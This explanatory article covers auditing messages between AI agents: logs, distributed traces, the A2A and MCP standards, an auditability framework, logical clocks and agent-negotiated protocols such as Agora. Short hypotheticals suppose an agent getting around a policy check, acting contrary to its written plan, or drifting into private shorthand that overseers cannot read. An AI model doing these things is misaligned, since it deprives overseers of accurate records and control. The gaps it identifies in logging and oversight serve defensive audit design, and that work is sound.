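# Auditing communication between AI agents that change how they communicate

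## What does it mean to audit communication between AI agents?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as calling software tools or messaging other agents. When several agents share a job, they pass much of the work to each other in messages that no person reads at the time. Auditing that communication means reconstructing it afterwards from stored evidence to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who is responsible. Auditing is difficult because agents can change how they communicate while they work, so an auditor cannot count on knowing in advance what the messages will look like.

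Suppose a human operator asks agent A to write to a customer, and agent A hands part of the task to agent B. Agent B picks a third-party skill (an add-on that gives an agent a new ability), and the skill calls an outside service. The service returns sensitive data, which agent B puts into the email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone at the company has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

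*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the two examples that make up this case, and adds that the log shows agent B's call to the outside service but not that agent A started the task, or that the skill was chosen while the task was already running. An investigator with only that log would probably blame agent B, the one agent named in it. That may be right, but agent A may have asked for more data than the email needed, or the skill may have fetched fields that nobody requested. The investigator can't tell from the log which explanation is correct.

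### The basic terms

Agents A and B form a multi-agent system, a set of agents whose actions or messages affect one another. A message is anything one agent sends another, such as an English sentence, a filled-in form, a file, or a mixture of these. A channel is any route by which information passes from one agent to another, including routes nobody intended for that purpose. If agent A saves its notes in a folder that agent B reads, the folder is a channel, even if neither agent addresses a message to the other.

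A protocol is the set of rules for what messages look like, what they mean and when agents send them. The idea comes from computer networking, where machines that different people built can exchange data only if they share such rules (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*).

A log is a stored sequence of recorded events, such as every outside call that agent B made on a given day. A trace links the records of one task as it passes through several agents and tools. In the email case, it would run from the operator's request through both agents to the skill, the service and the email itself. A task's path through users, agents and tools is its delegation chain. An audit trail is a log that someone keeps and protects so that a third party can use it as evidence. Agent B's log does not meet this standard because it has no link back to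 agent A, and the customer has little reason to believe it if the company can edit it undetected.

An audit needs records because running the agents again may not reproduce what happened. Language models produce their output partly at random, and *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, lists the resulting lack of repeatability among the things that hinder tracing and compliance auditing. A second run might well produce a harmless email even if the first email was harmful.

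### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, which people tend to conflate in everyday use. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Nian and colleagues list five conditions for this, from recording the actions themselves to protecting the record against alteration. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

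Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is almost true by definition, since nobody can determine compliance without evidence. The claim is more useful as a reason to keep records even as models become better behaved. Nian and colleagues argue that many failures in deployed systems come from the deployment rather than the model: changing outside services, updated skills, human approvals and the combination of several agents. In the email case, both agents could have followed their instructions and the data would still have gone out if the outside service had started returning an extra field.

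Accountability in this sense is narrower than legal liability. A company could accept liability for everything its agents do, and compensate the customer, without keeping any logs. But it could not then find the faulty component, show that it had followed its own policy, or bill whoever supplied the skill.

Observability is the degree to which developers can see what a system is doing. It draws on much of the same data as auditing but serves debugging. A developer investigating a slow response can work from a sample of the traffic, delete it after a week, and has no particular reason to fear that a colleague has altered it. An auditor needs a complete record that is kept for longer and protected from tampering, because a missing message may be the one that matters, a complaint may arrive months later, and the company that holds the log may have an interest in what it contains. Nian and colleagues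 judge that observability tools do not address at all who was responsible or whether anyone can trust the record. They base this on a 2024 survey of 17 such tools and did not test current products, so it is better evidence about what people have built these tools to do than about any tool on sale today.

Monitoring means watching a system live so that a person or another program can step in. A monitor might have held the email before it was sent, which the customer would surely have preferred. But holding it would not have settled whose mistake it was, and the same question can come up later about any message that a monitor lets through. Auditing therefore needs a record that remains after the messages are sent.

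### What agents can change

If engineers fixed every protocol beforehand, most of this would be a matter of careful bookkeeping, because the auditor could look the protocol up. Agents built on language models can rework the exchange themselves. Adaptation, as the term applies here, is a change that agents make on their own in the format, the protocol or the partners of their communication. (A new version of a standard that its human maintainers publish is not adaptation, although an auditor needs to know about that too.)

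Agents can change the format of their messages. Agents A and B might begin by describing customers to each other in full sentences and, after dozens of exchanges, send only a customer number and a two-letter code for the problem. Shorter messages save time and money because models have less text to read and write. An auditor may be able to work out the codes from earlier messages if someone saved them.

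The agents can also change the protocol. Agent B might propose that any request it has not answered within ten minutes counts as refused, and agent A might agree. Silence that used to mean B was still working would then mean B had refused. Such changes let two agents that repeat an unusual job adopt a procedure that fits it, without waiting for a standards body to define one. They are a bigger problem for an auditor than abbreviation, because the meaning of the messages can change while their wording stays the same.

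Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source agent protocols by how far their message schemas can vary. Two allow only one schema, and five let agents choose among several that the designers defined in advance. Only two, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate new schemas while they run, and Agora at least is a research prototype. However, agents that can send each other free text can agree on a new rule by writing it down, without special support from the protocol.

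Finally, agents can change whom they talk to. Agent B might find that the customer's contract is in Portuguese and bring in a translation agent that another firm runs. This way, the original agents don't need every skill that a task turns out to require. In the most dynamic systems that Sander and colleagues describe, the agents' roles, relationships and even number can change over time. The record may then be incomplete even if every message is conventional, because a company that the auditor has never heard of now does part of the task and holds part of the evidence.

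### The two common standards

In late 2026, two open standards cover much of agents' communication. Agent2Agent (A2A) is for communication between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file in which an agent's operator publishes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". A Message consists of parts, which may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. An Artifact is the task's output. In the email case, agent A would read agent B's card, send B a message, track the resulting task's state and receive the draft email as an artifact.

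The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says over 150 organizations back A2A and reports production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, where Huawei's assistant hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. These figures come from a promoter of A2A, and organizations can back a standard without using it, but A2A is clearly past the proposal stage.

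A2A's designers chose to treat the agent at the other end as opaque, and for an auditor this limit is the most important fact about the protocol. Ghumare explains that the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. An A2A record of the email case would therefore show the hand-over from Agent A to Agent B, which Agent B's own log lacked, but not how Agent B got the sensitive data. A smaller gap is that a server may answer a request that takes little work with a bare message and create no task, so a trace assembled from task identifiers alone would miss that exchange.

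MCP covers communication between agent B and its tools. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). In December 2025, the project announced that Anthropic was donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers published the current version on 28 July 2026 and report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

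That version removes sessions, the standing connections whose identifier used to tie one request to the next. An auditor now has to link successive calls some other way, for instance through a handle that the server issues and the model passes back. Individual calls are easier to audit, though, because each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. The tool's name also appears in an outer header, so a gateway can record which tool an agent called without opening the body of the message.

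The maintainers also deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months, though new software should not adopt it. A comparison of the two versions by the Agentic AI Foundation describes the feature as a way for a server to send log messages to its client, and points developers to general-purpose tools such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs. A commentary on the Foundation's site presents this as a welcome narrowing of MCP's responsibilities. That seems sensible as engineering, but a company can now follow the standard fully and have no usable record, because keeping one is a separate decision. Similarly, Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement were widely absent across their whole sample.

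### Fixed formats and free ones

An obvious remedy is to make all agents use one strict format, and researchers tried roughly this long before language models. In KQML, a language for software agents from the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA-ACL, every message had a label for the kind of act it performed, such as asking or telling. In FIPA-ACL, for instance, set fields held the sender, the receiver and the content. Such logs are easy to audit because a simple program can list every question that never got an answer. But these languages depended on vocabularies of concepts that people had to build by hand. In *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 newer protocols, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) conclude that these older languages were often too rigid or brittle for open-ended settings.

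Any scheme for auditing adaptive agents has to balance readability against flexibility. A fixed format is easy to read and check, but it cannot serve tasks its designers did not foresee. Agents can handle those tasks if the format is free, but they may then leave a record that nobody can interpret.

In practice, a fixed form may not cover everything agents need to communicate. Suppose the company makes agents A and B use a form with a list of permitted purposes: billing, delivery and complaint. A customer writes that her husband has died and that she needs to take over his contract. No purpose on the list fits, so either the agents turn her away, or agent A picks "complaint" and explains the real situation in the remarks field. In the second case, the form passes every automatic check even though everything that matters is in free text.

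Free formats can be hard to audit in two ways. A person can read plain English, but a program cannot reliably apply a rule such as "send no personal data to outside services" to it. A compact code that the agents invented is easy for a program to process if somebody kept the definition, but without the definition neither a program nor a person can do much with the code.

A2A and MCP fix the outer fields of a message (the envelope) but largely let agents fill in the content as they like. Yuan and colleagues show that such protocols ensure that a message is well formed, but not that two agents understand it in the same way. Their example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield, which a human travel agent would answer by asking which Springfield. Both standards allow an agent to ask for clarification: an A2A task can pause in an "input required" state, and an MCP server can request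 a missing detail in the middle of a call. But neither specifies how two agents should settle the meaning of an ambiguous request, so the receiving agent has to notice that there is more than one Springfield. If it doesn't notice and books the wrong one, the log will contain a valid message and the wrong booking, and an auditor cannot tell from it whether the sender was vague or the receiver careless. In the systems Yuan and colleagues survey, meaning is often settled in prompts and application-specific code, which a log of messages alone would not capture.

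Sander and colleagues argue that rigid schemas save agents from having to negotiate, while schemas that evolve at run time are more versatile but add text and delay. They inferred this from the designs and did not measure it. If they are right, designers will want fixed formats for routine work and free ones for new tasks. The email case would then leave a structured record of who handed what to whom, along with a paragraph of free text in which agent A explained what it wanted, and blame would depend mostly on that paragraph.

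## What must the record of a message contain?

An audit of the email case has to end in a finding, such as "agent B sent customer data to an outsider without approval, at agent A's request, and nobody has altered the log since". Nian and colleagues work backwards from findings like this to what a log must hold. They call the finding a verdict and write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν (nu) is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ (sigma) is the record's protection against alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on one of their five conditions for auditability, and each condition has two measures.

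| Part of the verdict | Auditor's question | Condition | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Context (c) | In what circumstances? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
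| Compliance (ν) | Did it follow the policy? | Policy checkability | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record allows someone to determine it |
| Responsibility (r) | Who or what was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain; average length of the recovered chain |
| Integrity (σ) | Can anyone trust the record? | Evidence integrity | Strength of protection on a four-level scale; time it takes to verify |

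One measure per condition would miss a lot. A log could have an entry for every database call and still be useless if the entries omit what the agent asked for and what it got back. Its coverage would be 100%, but its fidelity, the share of necessary fields that are preserved, would be close to zero.

Context is easy to overlook because the actions can look complete without it. Suppose agent B drafted an email, a policy check blocked it, agent B rewrote it, a person approved the new version and agent B sent it. If the log shows only the first draft and the sending, it covers two of the five phases (a coverage of 0.4), and an auditor can't tell whether agent B found a way around the check or got proper approval. A phase may also be missing from a log because it never happened, for example if no check ran. Nian and colleagues suggest that agents might have to log the start and end of every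 phase to distinguish unrecorded phases from ones that never happened, and they treat this as an open problem.

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it meets thresholds that the company sets for seven of the ten measures. The other three (the delay, the average chain length and the verification time) describe how good an audit would be or how much effort it would take. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds and have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of what to ask for than as a way to grade systems.

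### Rules that a record cannot decide

When an auditor checks a rule against a log, the result can be comply, violate or undecidable. Suppose a person must approve every email that contains customer data. An email complied if the log shows an approval timestamped before it, and violated the rule if the log shows a refusal there instead. But if the log has no field for approvals, approved and unapproved emails leave identical entries, so the result is undecidable. The final verdict must be comply or violate, so an undecidable rule leaves the audit unfinished. Counting it as a pass would reward the company for not recording approvals.

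Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that a rule is undecidable if it needs a field that the record lacks for every step that could bear on the rule. A record can decide a rule only if the recorded fields of all those steps, pooled together, include every field the rule needs. Here the steps are the approval and the sending. A field missing from both is also missing from the pool, so the record cannot decide the rule. The same argument applies to every other rule that needs the field, so leaving one field out of the log's design can make all the approval rules undecidable, however many events the log holds.

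The proposition does not show that a rule is decidable whenever the pool contains the field it needs. If the log shows an approval for Monday's email but not for Tuesday's, the pool contains an approval field, but the rule is still undecidable for Tuesday's email. The proof also treats a field as necessary in some cases where an auditor can do without it. If only emails to outsiders need approval, an auditor can clear an email to a colleague without any approval field. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. Its value is mostly practical, because it implies that a company should choose its log fields by starting from its rules.

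This applies only to structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields, not to rules about what the wording of an email reveals.

### A worked example

Suppose agents A and B carry out ten actions relevant to the company's rules. Agent A's actions have a delegation chain of two links (agent A and the operator), and agent B's have three (agent B, agent A and the operator). The log has no entry for two of agent B's actions, and for three others it names agent B but not who assigned the work.

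| | Agent A | Agent B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant actions | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Actions with an entry | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Actions with a complete chain | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 4/4 = 1.0 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Attribution completeness | 4/4 = 1.0 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Average recovered chain | 8/4 = 2.0 | 6/6 = 1.0 | 14/10 = 1.4 |

Attribution completeness is calculated over all ten actions, including the two without entries. Dividing by only the eight with entries would give 0.625, and removing the three entries with broken chains from the log would then raise the score. The average recovered chain has 1.4 links, compared with 2.6 for a perfect log.

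Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct an action: the tool, the input, the output and the time. If five of the eight entries have all four and three have only the tool and the time, fidelity is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 8, or about 0.81.

Coverage is fairly high at 0.8, but all the gaps are in agent B's part of the work, where the data went out. The measures also give every action equal weight, so coverage would still be 0.8 if one of the two missing actions were the email itself.

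Someone also has to know that there were ten actions, because the log has only eight entries and doesn't show how many there should be. Developers testing a system can count the actions because they set up the test. An investigator after an incident needs a second source, such as the outside service's own list of the calls it received. The measures are therefore better suited to testing a system in advance than to judging a log after something has gone wrong.

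### How a trace follows a task

The broken chains in the example are a familiar problem in web services, where one click can set off requests to dozens of programs. Engineers deal with it through distributed tracing. Every task gets a trace identifier, and every operation within the task gets a span, a small record with its own identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of the span that led to it (its parent). In the email case, tracing would work as follows:

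1. The operator's request reaches agent A. The software around agent A creates a trace identifier, T1, and opens span S1 for handling the request.
2. Agent A hands part of the task to agent B. The software opens span S2 with S1 as its parent, and attaches the values T1 and S2 to the outgoing message.
3. Agent B's software reads the attached values and opens span S3, with trace T1 and parent S2.
4. Agent B calls the skill (span S4, parent S3), and the skill calls the outside service (span S5, parent S4). Each call carries the trace identifier and the caller's span identifier.
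5. Each program sends its finished spans to a collector, which picks out those marked T1 and uses the parents to rebuild the tree.

An auditor who starts from the call to the outside service can now go back from S5 to S1 and find agent A. The attached values are called the trace context. W3C's *Trace Context*, a web standard, defines their format and the HTTP headers (labels sent with a web request) that carry them. *Tracing Remote Agents*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes this method for agents that communicate over A2A.

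The chain is complete only if every program passes the context on. If the skill drops it, the outside call starts a new trace or none at all, and the auditor's tree ends at S4. According to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, MCP clients and servers produce separate traces unless a developer links them.

A parent link shows that one operation started another, but not that either relied on the other. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor has to infer from a trace what each step relied on. If agent B took the customer's data from notes that agent A left in a shared folder during an earlier job, agent A's work affected the email, but no parent link connects the two.

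### What the standards specify

The tracing standard OpenTelemetry has naming rules for agents' spans, the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which define one span for creating an agent and another for invoking one. The invocation span has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. Only the type of operation and the model's provider are required in every case, and even the provider's name may be wrong, since the software that writes the trace fills it in from the information it has.

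The conventions mark the chat history, which includes what the agents wrote to each other, and the system's instructions as "opt-in", so software records them only if someone turns the option on. Privacy and storage are among the good reasons for this, but a company that keeps the default can show that agent A invoked agent B and not what agent A asked for. None of the required or recommended fields identify the person the agent acts for. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on the Kubernetes platform, would add that person's identifier to the baggage, a set of extra values that can travel with the trace context.

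The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they had moved to their own repository but had no official release there as of 21 August 2026. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that holds the provider. Older software is supposed to keep writing the old names by default, so two agents in one trace may use different names for the same thing. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the conventions each agent used.

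A2A recommends tracing but doesn't require it. Its enterprise guidance advises agents on both sides to pass trace context in HTTP headers, log task identifiers and keep an audit trail of significant events, such as the creation of a task or access to sensitive data. It doesn't define what an audit entry should contain. According to the same guidance, A2A messages carry no user or client identity, because agents prove who they are in the HTTP layer. If a company saves the message bodies but discards the headers, its records therefore won't show who sent each message.

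Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent". In the Agentic AI Foundation's examples, the client's messages have the role "user". When agent A hands work to agent B, agent A is the client, so its instructions would appear under "user" even though no person wrote them. An auditor who doesn't know this could easily blame the operator for something agent A made up.

A company can't count on getting missing messages back from the other side either. Under A2A's specification, a client can ask for a task's history, but the server may return fewer messages than requested, so each side has to save its own copies. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, calls for enhancements to A2A partly because companies must be able to trace the entire history of their agents' interactions for audits.

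The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has gone furthest in specifying where trace context goes. An accepted proposal sets the names and formats of three entries for trace context and baggage in a request's metadata, so that different programs will recognize them. The proposal applies when software passes trace context, but does not require any software to do so. For instance, MCP's official Ruby kit passes the entries through unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to tracing software, as MCP's *Server Context* explains.

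### A minimal envelope

To decide what to record, a company can list its rules, note the fields that each rule needs and make sure that the log has them all. The fields will differ between a bank and a travel agency, but almost any audit of messages between agents will need the following.

| Field | Question it answers | Part of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | Are these two entries about the same message? | Action |
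| Sender and recipient, with versions | Which agents took part, and in what state? | Responsibility |
| Original requester and delegation chain | On whose behalf did the sender act? | Responsibility |
| Task identifier | Which job did the message belong to? | Context |
| Trace, span and parent span | Which operation led to this one? | Context, responsibility |
| Clock time of sending and receipt | When did it happen, and did it meet a deadline? | Context, compliance |
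| Logical counter | Could the sender have known about another event? | Context, responsibility |
| Protocol and version | Which rules gave the message its meaning? | Context |
| Approval or policy decision | Did anyone, or any check, permit it? | Compliance |
| The content, or a reference to a stored copy | What did the message communicate? | Action |

None of these fields restricts what the agents write. Agents A and B could switch from full sentences to two-letter codes, and the envelope would stay the same. If the agents have defined the codes in a protocol document, the protocol field can point to it. The software around the agents should fill in the envelope wherever it can, because a language model may omit a field or get it wrong. The table has no row for integrity because the company protects that through how it stores the log, for example with digital signatures.

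The delegation chain is probably the hardest field to fill. Nian and colleagues' own guardrail, Aegis, saves the full input and output of each tool call but only part of the chain behind it. They list capturing the whole chain across frameworks with no common format as an unsolved problem. This is harder still when agents find new partners as they work, because a new partner's software may not pass on what it received.

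### Putting events in order

Clock times can be misleading when several agents write to a log at once. Suppose that while agent B is working, the operator tells agent A to leave out the customer's account history. Agent A passes this correction to agent B at 10:00:07 by its own clock, and the log shows agent B fetching the history at 10:00:09. Sorted by time, these entries suggest that agent B ignored the correction. But agent B's clock may run three seconds fast, or the correction may not have arrived until 10:00:10.

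In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed ordering events by whether one could have affected another. One event happened before another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. To track this order, each agent keeps a counter, adds one to it at every event and sends the current value with each message. When an agent receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the value in the message.

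| Event | Counter |
|---|---|
| Agent A receives the operator's request | 1 |
| Agent A sends the task to agent B | 2 |
| Agent B receives the task | 3 |
| Agent A receives the operator's correction | 3 |
| Agent A sends the correction to agent B | 4 |
| Agent B fetches the account history | 4 |
| Agent B receives the correction | 5 |

Agent B fetched the history at 4 and received the correction at 5, so it could not have known about the correction when it fetched the history. Agent B's log would be enough to show that in a case this small. With fifty agents passing corrections to each other, the auditor can use the counters instead of comparing fifty clocks.

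An event that happened before another always has the lower counter, but a lower counter doesn't prove that an event happened before another. The correction reached agent A at 3 and agent B fetched the history at 4, yet no message connects the two events. A vector clock removes this ambiguity by giving each agent a list of counters, one for every agent it knows of. The correction's arrival at agent A would then be (3, 0) and the fetch (2, 2). Each list is larger than the other in one position, so the events were concurrent. But the list needs another counter whenever an agent joins, which makes vector clocks awkward for systems whose agents keep bringing in new partners.

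The record needs clock times even if it also gives the logical order of messages. If agents A and B have agreed that ten minutes of silence means refusal, only clock times can show whether ten minutes had passed. An auditor also needs them to match the log with outside evidence, such as a customer's complaint.

Nian and colleagues leave this problem aside because they model a run as one sequence of timestamped steps. This choice affects their measures. They define a phase as a series of consecutive steps with the same label, so if agent A takes three drafting steps while agent B takes three research steps, the merged sequence could contain anywhere from two to six phases, depending on how the steps interleave. Computing phases separately for each agent would avoid this.

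### Does recorded reasoning show causes?

An envelope shows that agent A asked agent B for something, and an auditor will usually want to know why. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, present a logging framework that tries to capture reasons as well. It wraps an agent's functions in recording code, without changes to the agent itself, and sorts what it records into three "surfaces":

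- The operational surface covers the agent's function calls: when each call started and ended, whether it failed, and a summary of its input and result.
- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the language model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning, plan or reflection that the model writes out.
- The contextual surface covers dealings with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and files.

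Records from the operational, contextual and cognitive surfaces share an envelope with an identifier, a trace and span, and a clock time, but no logical counter. In the email case, the operational record would show that agent B called the skill, the contextual record would show that the skill queried the outside service, and the cognitive record would contain what agent B wrote about its plan beforehand. Most logs contain less than this, and the shared trace identifier means an auditor doesn't have to match the three records by hand.

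The framework's design suits debugging better than auditing in some respects. It often stores summaries, such as the number of rows a database returned, but auditing the email case requires knowing which fields it returned. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed the framework so that a logging failure never stops the agent. A developer would want that, but a company that must account for every disclosure of customer data might prefer the email to wait until the log works again. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

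AlSayyad and colleagues describe the cognitive surface as capturing the agent's "internal deliberations", and say that the framework links them causally to the agent's actions. The recording code, however, looks for a marked stretch of reasoning in the model's output and saves it under the same trace as the function call. This link shows only that the text and the action belong to the same piece of work, and in what order they came. If the model's provider doesn't expose the reasoning, the framework can't save it.

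A language model that writes out a plan before acting has that plan in its input when it produces the action, so the plan can influence the action. This makes the plan better evidence of why the model acted than an explanation requested a week later. But the model may also respond to things in its input that the plan never mentions, or it may write a plan and then do something else. Showing that a stated reason made a difference would take an experiment, such as running the step many times with and without the sentence that states it and comparing the results. A log can't show this by itself, but it can preserve the inputs that the experiment needs.

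Recorded reasoning is therefore most useful to an auditor alongside the other two surfaces. Suppose agent B wrote that it needed the customer's name and address, but the full reply from the outside service also contains a payment history. The auditor then has good evidence that the stated plan did not include the extra data, and should check the skill's query next. The auditor still doesn't know why agent B copied the payment history into the email, and the plan may not mention it.

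## How can a log keep up when agents invent new protocols?

A message's envelope can name the protocol, but the name only helps auditors who can look the protocol up. A version number is enough for A2A because its maintainers publish the specification, but nobody publishes the rules that two agents recently worked out between themselves.

The most developed answer is Agora, a protocol that agents use to agree on other protocols (a meta-protocol). *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, October 2024) introduced it to make communication between agents cheaper, not to support auditing. But Agora also gives each new protocol a written description and a permanent name, both of which an auditor would otherwise lack.

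### Why agents would write their own protocols

Marro and colleagues want three properties from communication in a large network of agents. Versatility means the agents can exchange many kinds of messages, efficiency means running the agents and sending the messages takes few resources, and portability means developers need little effort to support the protocol. They argue that no format achieves all three, and call this the Agent Communication Trilemma.

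Their example of a portable format is a standard for exchanging banking data. It uses a fixed set of well-known concepts, so many developers can implement it, but agents can use it only to discuss banking. Agents built for the Semantic Web, an older project to publish facts in formal vocabularies, can describe almost anything, but a developer has to program each agent to interpret each vocabulary. Natural language is versatile, and also portable because language models already understand it. But running a model costs far more than running an ordinary program, and sentences can be ambiguous. The trilemma is a generalization from examples like these and has not been proved.

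Agora gets around the trilemma by using different formats for different exchanges. Frequent exchanges use established protocols and code that people wrote. For less frequent ones, agents agree on a structured format and their language models write the code to handle it. If an exchange is frequent for only one of the two agents, that agent can use code while the other has its model read each message. Agents use natural language for rare exchanges and when something breaks.

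### From conversation to code

The central object in Agora is the protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to know to take part in a protocol. Its name is its hash, the short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the text. No central body has to hand out names, and even a small change to the text produces a new name. An exchange develops roughly like this:

1. One agent sends another a request in natural language and leaves the field for the protocol's hash empty.
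2. After several similar requests, one of the agents proposes a protocol. They negotiate in natural language until they agree on a document.
3. The next request has three fields: the hash of the document, a list of web addresses where the receiver can download it, and a body in the agreed format.
4. If the receiver doesn't have the document, it downloads a copy, checks that the hash matches and stores it. If it can't use the protocol, it replies "rejected".
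5. The receiver's language model reads the document and answers. If similar requests keep coming, the model writes a routine, a small program that answers them from then on without the model.
6. If the routine fails unexpectedly, the agents return to natural language.

An auditor who counts failures from the status field of these replies would miss most ordinary errors. If the protocol document prescribes an error message, such as "unknown location", the agent should send that message with the status "success" and keep "failure" for problems that the document doesn't cover. The messages also don't show whether a routine or a language model produced the answer, because Agora leaves that choice to each agent.

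### Two early demonstrations

Marro and colleagues first tried Agora with two agents. One managed bookings for a guided-tour service in London using Meta's Llama 3 405B, and the other supplied weather forecasts using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The booking agent proposed the fields, the weather agent added formats and units, and the booking agent accepted. Under the final document, a request contains a date and a location. The reply contains the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and a condition, which is "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy".

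Negotiating this protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model fees, while the average natural-language exchange cost $0.020. The protocol therefore becomes cheaper overall on its third use, if running a routine costs almost nothing. This was a single negotiation about a simple subject, so it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

The second demonstration had 100 agents: 85 assistants with requests and 15 servers that offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food deliveries. After three exchanges of the same kind with a server, an assistant looked for an existing protocol, and after five it started negotiating a new one. Three databases stored protocol documents and shared them with one another, so agents could adopt protocols that others had negotiated. Handling 1,000 queries cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 for a network that used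 only natural language.

Natural-language messages accounted for 54% of the Agora network's cost, checking whether existing protocols were suitable for 22%, writing routines for 17%, and negotiation for only 6%. An auditor of such a network would therefore find both plain language and structured messages, often between the same two agents.

These figures are early evidence about cost, based on 2024 models and prices. They don't measure how often the assistants answered correctly. The setting was also fairly easy. Every task took one round of communication, the researchers had decided in advance which agents could contact each other, and some tools were stand-ins, such as a taxi tool that didn't send a taxi.

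### What has followed

The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, has taken up the idea. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-protocol layer between a layer for identity and encryption and a layer for finding agents and describing their services. One agent sends a request in natural language with its needs, the inputs, the expected outputs and some candidate protocols. The other agent accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal. Once they agree, both agents generate code, negotiate test data and debug the code together before using the protocol for real work. If their needs change, they repeat the process.

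Agora has no such joint test. It lets each agent write its routine separately, so a mistake may not be found until the routine is used. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that negotiation is slow and would be very expensive if agents did it for every exchange, so they want agents to save and share the results. Their white paper describes a design and reports no measurements of cost or reliability.

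Neither design seems close to common use. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (August 2025), a review comparing agents built on language models with older ones, judged that proposals like Agora were at a very early stage and might not be widely accepted. Naming a protocol by its hash is less unusual. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that the chat protocol of Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for agents, has an identifier of this kind. But that protocol has a fixed list of message types, and agents don't negotiate it.

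An auditor in late 2026 is therefore more likely to meet agents that have drifted into a private shorthand than agents that run Agora. But a company can borrow the useful part of Agora by requiring agents to write a protocol document whenever they adopt a shorthand, and having the software around them put the document's hash in the envelope.

### Protocol documents as evidence

Marro and colleagues did not propose Agora as an audit framework, so what follows is an inference from its design. Suppose that every message has the same envelope, that the envelope contains the hash of a protocol document, and that the log archives each document when its hash first appears. The agents can then change the content of their messages as much as they like, and an auditor can still decode it. The people who build the log don't have to foresee any of the protocols. (The method works for text and structured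 data, but not for latent messages, which models exchange as internal numbers.)

The archive needs more than the documents:

- **The full text of each document, and of every document it refers to.** Agora allows one document to build on another by citing its hash, so the archive has to follow these references to the end.
- **The negotiation transcript.** In the weather demonstration, it shows that the weather agent proposed the four permitted conditions. If someone later asks why there was no way to report fog, this is the only place to find out.
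- **Who accepted the document, and when.** In Agora, a receiver can accept a protocol simply by answering a message that uses it. An explicit entry is better evidence, preferably with a digital signature, which agents on the Agent Network Protocol could produce because each has its own cryptographic keys.
- **The version of each routine, and when it was in use.** Both agents write a routine for the same document, and either can replace its routine without changing the document's hash.
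- **What handled each message.** This may have been a program that a person wrote, a particular version of a routine, or a language model.

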